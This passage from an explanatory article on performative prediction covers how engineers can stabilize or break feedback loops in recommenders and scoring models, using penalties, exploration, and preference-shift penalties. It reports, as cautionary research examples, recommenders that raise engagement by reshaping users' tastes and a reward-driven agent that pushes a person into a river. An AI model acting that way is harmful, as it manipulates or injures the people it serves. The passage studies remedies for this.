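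The guarantees require large samples in each round, data that respond smoothly to the model, and, if the form of the response is unknown, a statistical model flexible enough to describe it. The region for the stable point also requires ρ to be below 1. Engineers can't confirm this from their estimates of g, which describe only models close to those they have deployed. Since ρ < 1 implies that there is only one stable point, the method assumes that there are no other equilibria, and a narrow region is not evidence for that assumption. The method also needs more altered deployments as the number of parameters grows, so it is better suited to models with few parameters.

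### Are there other equilibria?

The methods answer different questions about a loop:

| Method | Does a loop exist? | How strong is it? | Are there other equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting the model | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Ratio of past changes | Only if nothing else changed | Yes, if the response is linear | Assumes a linear response |
| Small random noise | Yes | Near the current state | Can't tell |
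| Holdout group or random predictions | Shows whether predictions affect outcomes | Average effect on those tested | May reveal a better policy |
| Cutoffs | Shows whether predictions affect outcomes | Near the cutoff | Can't tell |
| Checkerboard detector | Yes, if predictions change the mix of cases | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Performative power | Shows whether the platform can move people | Lower bound | Can't tell |
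| Confidence regions | Yes | Near the current state, with a margin of error | Assumes there are none |

Small tests can be especially misleading at a settled point, because the response is weak near an attracting fixed point. Suppose the video app has settled on a prediction of 0, and its engineers raise the prediction to 5 percent for some visitors. Only 0.7 percent of them watch, so the engineers might conclude that predictions barely affect viewing. In the middle of the range, however, raising the prediction by one percentage point raises viewing by about 1.5 points.

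The engineers could learn more from a larger change. If they set the prediction to 60 percent for a random group of visitors, 64.8 percent of them would watch. The outcome is above the prediction but can't exceed 100 percent. By the argument from 1954, if the response is continuous, another correct prediction must lie between 60 and 100 percent. Repeated retraining from 60 percent would show whether the loop settles at that prediction.

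This experiment works because the app's visitors don't influence each other. When people do influence each other, as in the music market where they saw earlier visitors' downloads, an experiment on a few randomly chosen people can't show what a different equilibrium would look like. Researchers instead need separate populations, each with its own copy of the loop.

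## How to break a loop or prevent it

If a loop diverges or settles at a bad equilibrium, engineers can change how they refit the model, what they train it to minimize, where its data come from, or whether it is rewarded for influencing people. These changes solve different problems. For example, a method that makes a loop settle may do nothing to improve the equilibrium it reaches.

### Changing how the model is refitted

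The cheapest remedy is a penalty on large predictions. Take the video whose quality is worth 10 minutes of watching, and let each predicted minute add β minutes. If β is 1.5, plain retraining gives 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and so on without limit. Hardt has the engineers choose the prediction f that minimizes the average of

(f − y)² + δf²

where y is the actual watch time and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The best f is the average of y divided by 1 + δ, so

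next prediction = (10 + β × last prediction) / (1 + δ)

Each round now multiplies the error by β/(1 + δ), so the loop settles if β is below 1 + δ (and above −(1 + δ), for self-negating predictions). With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, the factor is 0.75, and the predictions run 0, 5, 8.75, 11.56 and approach 20. The engineers need only an upper bound on β, not its exact value.

This makes them less accurate. When the prediction is 20, people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, twice as long as predicted. In general, the actual outcome is 1 + δ times the settled prediction. Raising δ to 3 makes the loop settle faster, but the model then predicts 4 minutes when people watch for 16.

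The penalty may not be a problem for a platform that only wants to rank its videos, and it can even improve the ranking. With a penalty of δ, the prediction for an item with quality s and feedback β settles at s/(1 + δ − β). The two videos with a quality of 1 and feedback of 0.5 and 0.8 settled at 2 and 5 without a penalty. With δ = 1, they settle at 0.67 and 0.83. A video with a quality of 2 and feedback of 0.5 would settle at 4 without the penalty, below the second video, but with δ = 1 it settles at 1.33 and ranks first.

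Hardt also describes normalization, which rescales all the predictions after each refit so that their overall size stays the same. This prevents them from growing without limit, however strong the feedback. If the feedback is positive and equal for every item, the predictions approach the right proportions from almost any starting point, but slowly when the feedback is strong. With placement contributing 90 percent and quality 10 percent, the proof guarantees only that each round removes a tenth of the remaining discrepancy, measured on a scale based on angles.

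Anagnostides and colleagues object that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. They give no example, but this happens in the video app with three places on its screen. With the penalty, the app's next prediction is R(p)/(1 + δ), and the steepest slope of R is 1.5, so the convergence theorem applies once δ is above 0.5. But once δ passes 0.125, the fixed point where a video becomes a hit disappears, leaving only the fixed point at 0, and every video flops. Even a penalty of 0.1 raises the tipping point from 0.5 to about 0.64, so a video with a first guess of 0.55 flops instead of becoming a hit.

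The penalty does this because it pulls predictions toward zero. If the engineers penalized distance from 0.5 instead, with δ above 0.5, every video would settle at 0.5 whatever its first guess. That would at least treat equally good videos equally. Either way, whoever chooses the value that the penalty pulls toward is choosing the equilibrium. (Engineers who use a stable mixture avoid that choice, but their system never has to rest on a single model.)

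### Changing what the model is optimized for

A penalty of this kind helps retraining find a resting point. It doesn't help engineers leave a resting point that is bad. For that, Miller and colleagues propose minimizing the performative risk directly, in two stages. They work out the method for cases where the data shift in a straight line as the parameters change:

1. The engineers deploy a series of randomly chosen models and record the data that each one produces. A regression of the data on the parameters estimates how far the data move for each change in the model. The engineers also deploy a model with all its parameters at zero, to see the data without any influence.
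2. A computer uses these estimates to predict the data that any other model would produce, and searches for the model with the lowest loss on its own predicted data. This stage needs no further deployments.

In the biased coin example, two deployments are enough to find the optimum. When the forecaster deploys θ = 0, coins marked +1 land heads 70 percent of the time, and with θ = 0.5 they land heads 80 percent of the time. From these two results the forecaster can calculate the whole risk curve and choose the optimum, θ = 0.333. In the loop where retraining leads to the worst possible model, someone using the same method would find that the records equal 0.75θ and would choose −1 or 1.

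The alternative is to deploy slightly different models, compare their losses, and move step by step toward lower loss. For a model with d parameters, the number of records this stepwise search needs to get within Δ of the lowest risk is proportional to d²/Δ². The two-stage method needs a number proportional to d/Δ if each record has about as many measurements as the model has parameters. In the simulated bank from the 2020 work, Miller and colleagues found that a few thousand records were enough for the two-stage method, while the stepwise search had not finished after a million. When applicants responded weakly, both methods gave more accurate models than two forms of plain retraining. However, the simulated applicants adjusted their records exactly linearly, as the two-stage method assumes.

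Real responses may be nonlinear, in which case a line fitted to small trials can miss other equilibria, as it would in the video app. The first stage also harms people, since a bank that deploys random scoring models makes arbitrary decisions about real loans.

The more serious objection is that the method favors forecasts that steer outcomes if doing so reduces error. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast, but their standard deviation equals the published forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 10, which matches the average outcome and has an average squared error of 100. The optimal forecast is 5. It is 5 below the average outcome, but it halves the standard deviation, so the average squared error falls to 50.

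In a starker example, the average outcome always equals the model's prediction, and outcomes vary more when the prediction is higher. Every model is then performatively stable, and the optimal one predicts zero for everybody. If the outcomes were exam marks, following the method would mean telling all pupils that they will get zero, and they would then get zero.

Miller and colleagues suggest adding to the loss a penalty that grows as outcomes move away from a target, such as a low default rate. Under their conditions, the risk stays convex with this penalty, so the search for the optimum still works. Plain retraining would ignore the penalty. The designers still have to choose the target and decide how much accuracy to give up to reach it.

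### Changing where the data come from

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, describe plain retraining as a method that only exploits and never explores, meaning that it never involves trying something just to see what happens. A platform can explore by sometimes ignoring its predictions, as in the simulations where occasional random recommendations made popularity more consistent between runs.

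A platform can go further and train only on outcomes that its predictions didn't influence. Suppose it reserves 1 percent of a million visitors, shows them videos in random positions, and fits the model only to their records. Its predictions then no longer affect its later training data, so the loop can't run away, however strong the feedback. With 10,000 records for a video that half of these visitors watch, the estimate has a standard error of half a percentage point. The smaller sample is therefore adequate for popular videos, but much less so for a catalogue of millions.

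If random placement removes the platform's influence, the model predicts a watch time of 1 for both videos of equal quality, which is what the designers wanted to measure. But ordinary visitors see videos where the predictions put them, and they watch these two for 1.5 and 1.8. The model is now less accurate by the usual test, which compares its predictions with how long ordinary visitors watch, and an engineer who relies on that test may be tempted to restore the loop.

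A compromise is to mix data from visitors the system influences with data from visitors it doesn't. If a fraction h of the training records comes from the second group, the effective feedback falls from β to (1 − h)β. With β = 1.5, the loop settles if h is above one third. At h = 0.5, the factor per round is 0.75, the same as with a penalty of δ = 1. When a language model is trained on model-generated text, keeping real text in the training data steadies the loop in a similar way.

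Some exploration is more selective. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that every deployment gives engineers a batch of data as well as a score, and that the data also carry information about other models. An algorithm that uses the data can therefore rule out some poor models without deploying them. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) cites a method by Jagadeesan and others that explores to find a nearly optimal model. Like the two-stage method, it may reach that model by steering.

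Random choices are much harder to defend for prison sentences than for video recommendations. Reweighting existing records, as in the correction for police patrols, reduces the need for random choices, but it cannot recover what patrols would have found in a district they never visit.

### Changing what the system gains by influencing people

The methods so far leave an agent free to increase its reward by changing people's tastes, if the reward function allows it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to remove the incentive for such changes. They list a few kinds of change that they regard as fairly safe and penalize a recommender for straying from them, without trying to define a bad change.

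Engineers first train a model of users on past records of what people saw and chose. They use this model to simulate how people's preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone uses it. They then score each item a simulated user picks against three sets of preferences: those the user has at that moment, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed if all recommendations had been random. They train the recommender to maximize the sum of the three scores.

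Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes. A recommender could therefore raise engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows average totals for recommenders that planned ahead, in the version of the test where the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed.

| How the chosen items were judged | No penalty | With penalty |
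|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, people ended up engaged by items that their earlier selves would not have valued at all. The penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent, enough for a company to notice. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to raise that sum. A recommender trained only on the learned model of users did nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52, which is more encouraging. The learned model overestimated the unpenalized recommender, giving it 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still ranked the penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly.

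The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues remove the gain from causing such changes instead of penalizing them. In their main example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. Under the path-specific objective, training scores each action as if the person had stayed in place, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it still responds to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

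Designers could also have set a penalty of 11 for pushing, but they can't put a price on each possible change in a reader's opinions. The path-specific method needs only a baseline for how the opinions would otherwise develop, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

- **A default policy.** The engineers simulate what would happen to the reader under some trusted policy, such as random recommendations.
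- **A rule of thumb.** They assume that opinions drift in some typical way.
- **No change.** They score everything by the opinions the reader has now.

The researchers tested all three on the simulated news site by changing the score the outer loop used to pick winners. Each version slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to the training time. Context swapping looked better at first but eventually led to more drift. Readers' loyalty changed as fast as before, which the researchers intended because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

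The drift slowed but did not stop. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows the same topics more often. A penalty like that of Carroll and colleagues would count these side effects, which is a reason to use it when people's interests change easily.

Both methods also depend on a simulation. To apply a path-specific objective over several steps, engineers must know what a reader would click after seeing an article if it hadn't changed their opinions. No experiment can arrange that, because a reader can't see the article and also have their opinions develop as if they hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can measure the effect only for a single step, so estimates over more steps rest on assumptions about how people behave.

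### Who decides which changes count?

Some people want their preferences to change, and a penalty on preference shifts would discourage a recommender from helping them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that taught him to do so would help him. Ashton and Franklin argue that only a person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences, can distinguish this case from manipulation. Clicks don't reveal meta-preferences, since two people may click on the same trashy film, one happily and the other wishing they had better taste.

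Carroll and colleagues accept part of this. They call their approach conservative and expect it to penalize some harmless recommenders, and they don't want a system that works to keep people as they are. Ideally, they would compare each user with a version of that user who knew about everything on offer and could choose freely how to develop, but they use random recommendations as a stand-in.

Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline for how a user's preferences would develop. If nine tenths of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, random recommendations will be mostly gossip, and a taste for gossip will count as natural. If the baseline is the user's initial preferences instead, someone must decide when "initial" is, and a baseline set after a user has come to believe conspiracy theories would protect that belief. In practice, the company that runs the recommender will choose the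 baseline, and it has an interest in the choice.

Ashton and Franklin prefer to ask users. A recommender could show people the tastes it has inferred and let them correct it, or warn them how an item might affect them, as film ratings do. This gives the decision to the right person, but it only works if the effect is known in advance. They also admit that a system could aim to change people's meta-preferences and then follow the new ones faithfully. They present no experiment, so it is unknown how often people would answer such questions, or whether their answers would differ much from their clicks.

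### When withdrawing the model is not enough

The obvious way to break a loop is to switch the model off. Whether the environment then returns to its state before the model was deployed depends on how much current data affect later data, which the 2020 framework leaves out. Brown and colleagues include this effect by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next data depend on both the current model and the current data.

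In one example from Brown and colleagues, a fixed share of the population's behaviour adjusts to the newest model each round and the rest stays as it was. If that share is a fifth and a bank goes back to its old scoring model, four fifths of the unwanted effect remains after one round, about a third after five, and a tenth after ten. A bank that checked after one round might conclude that going back to the old model had failed. For the same reason, Brown and colleagues judge a model by its loss after people have finished responding to it.

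Memory also makes retraining less likely to settle. Suppose the next outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the current outcome + 0.6 × the prediction, and each refit sets the prediction to the latest outcome. Each round then multiplies the outcome by 1.2 and adds 1, so the outcome grows without limit. If the next outcome didn't depend on the current one, the loop would settle at 2.5. Waiting for people to finish responding before each refit doesn't make this loop settle either, because over the long run each extra unit of prediction adds 1.5 to the outcome.

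In these examples, the effects of the past fade under any model that the engineers leave in place. Brown and colleagues prove that this always happens if the transition map shrinks differences between populations by at least a fixed factor, so that two populations under the same model become more and more alike. Memory that fades in this way delays recovery but doesn't prevent it.

Permanent change is possible when the environment has more than one attracting point. Dong and colleagues study a response function with two, which for predictions x between 0 and 1 can be written as

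φ(x) = e^(1 − 1/(x(2 − x)))

with φ(0) = 0. Imagine an app that predicts what share of a neighbourhood will come to a weekly market, where people come if they expect others to. The predictions 0 and 1 both come true and both are attracting. Between them is a tipping point at about 0.227. Suppose that the market is full every week, and the organizers try to end the crowding by publishing a low forecast once. Afterwards the app goes back to refitting on the latest attendance.

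| Week | Forecast pushed to 0.30 | Forecast pushed to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.765 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.943 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The first push cuts attendance for a few weeks, then wears off completely. The second is only slightly larger but empties the market permanently. Smaller trials would not have revealed this, because the market fills again after the forecast is lowered by 10 or even 50 points.

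Suppose instead that the market was empty before the app existed, and that one mistaken forecast of 0.30 filled it. Switching the app off would not empty it again. People would go by last week's attendance, which is what the app was showing them anyway, and the same response function would keep the market full. Emptying the market would also take a larger forecasting error than filling it did: 77 points too low, compared with only 23 points too high.

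Engineers who want to push a loop out of a bad state therefore need to know roughly where the tipping point is. Dong and colleagues give conditions that identify a range of starting points from which the loop is sure to end up near a particular equilibrium, but they concede that the conditions are hard to check when little is known about how people respond. Engineers could eventually find the tipping point by pushing harder in stages, but they would have to publish a series of forecasts that they know to be wrong.

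Changing the response is sometimes easier than pushing against it. In the video app, for example, the tipping point disappears if visitors need to see a video only once.
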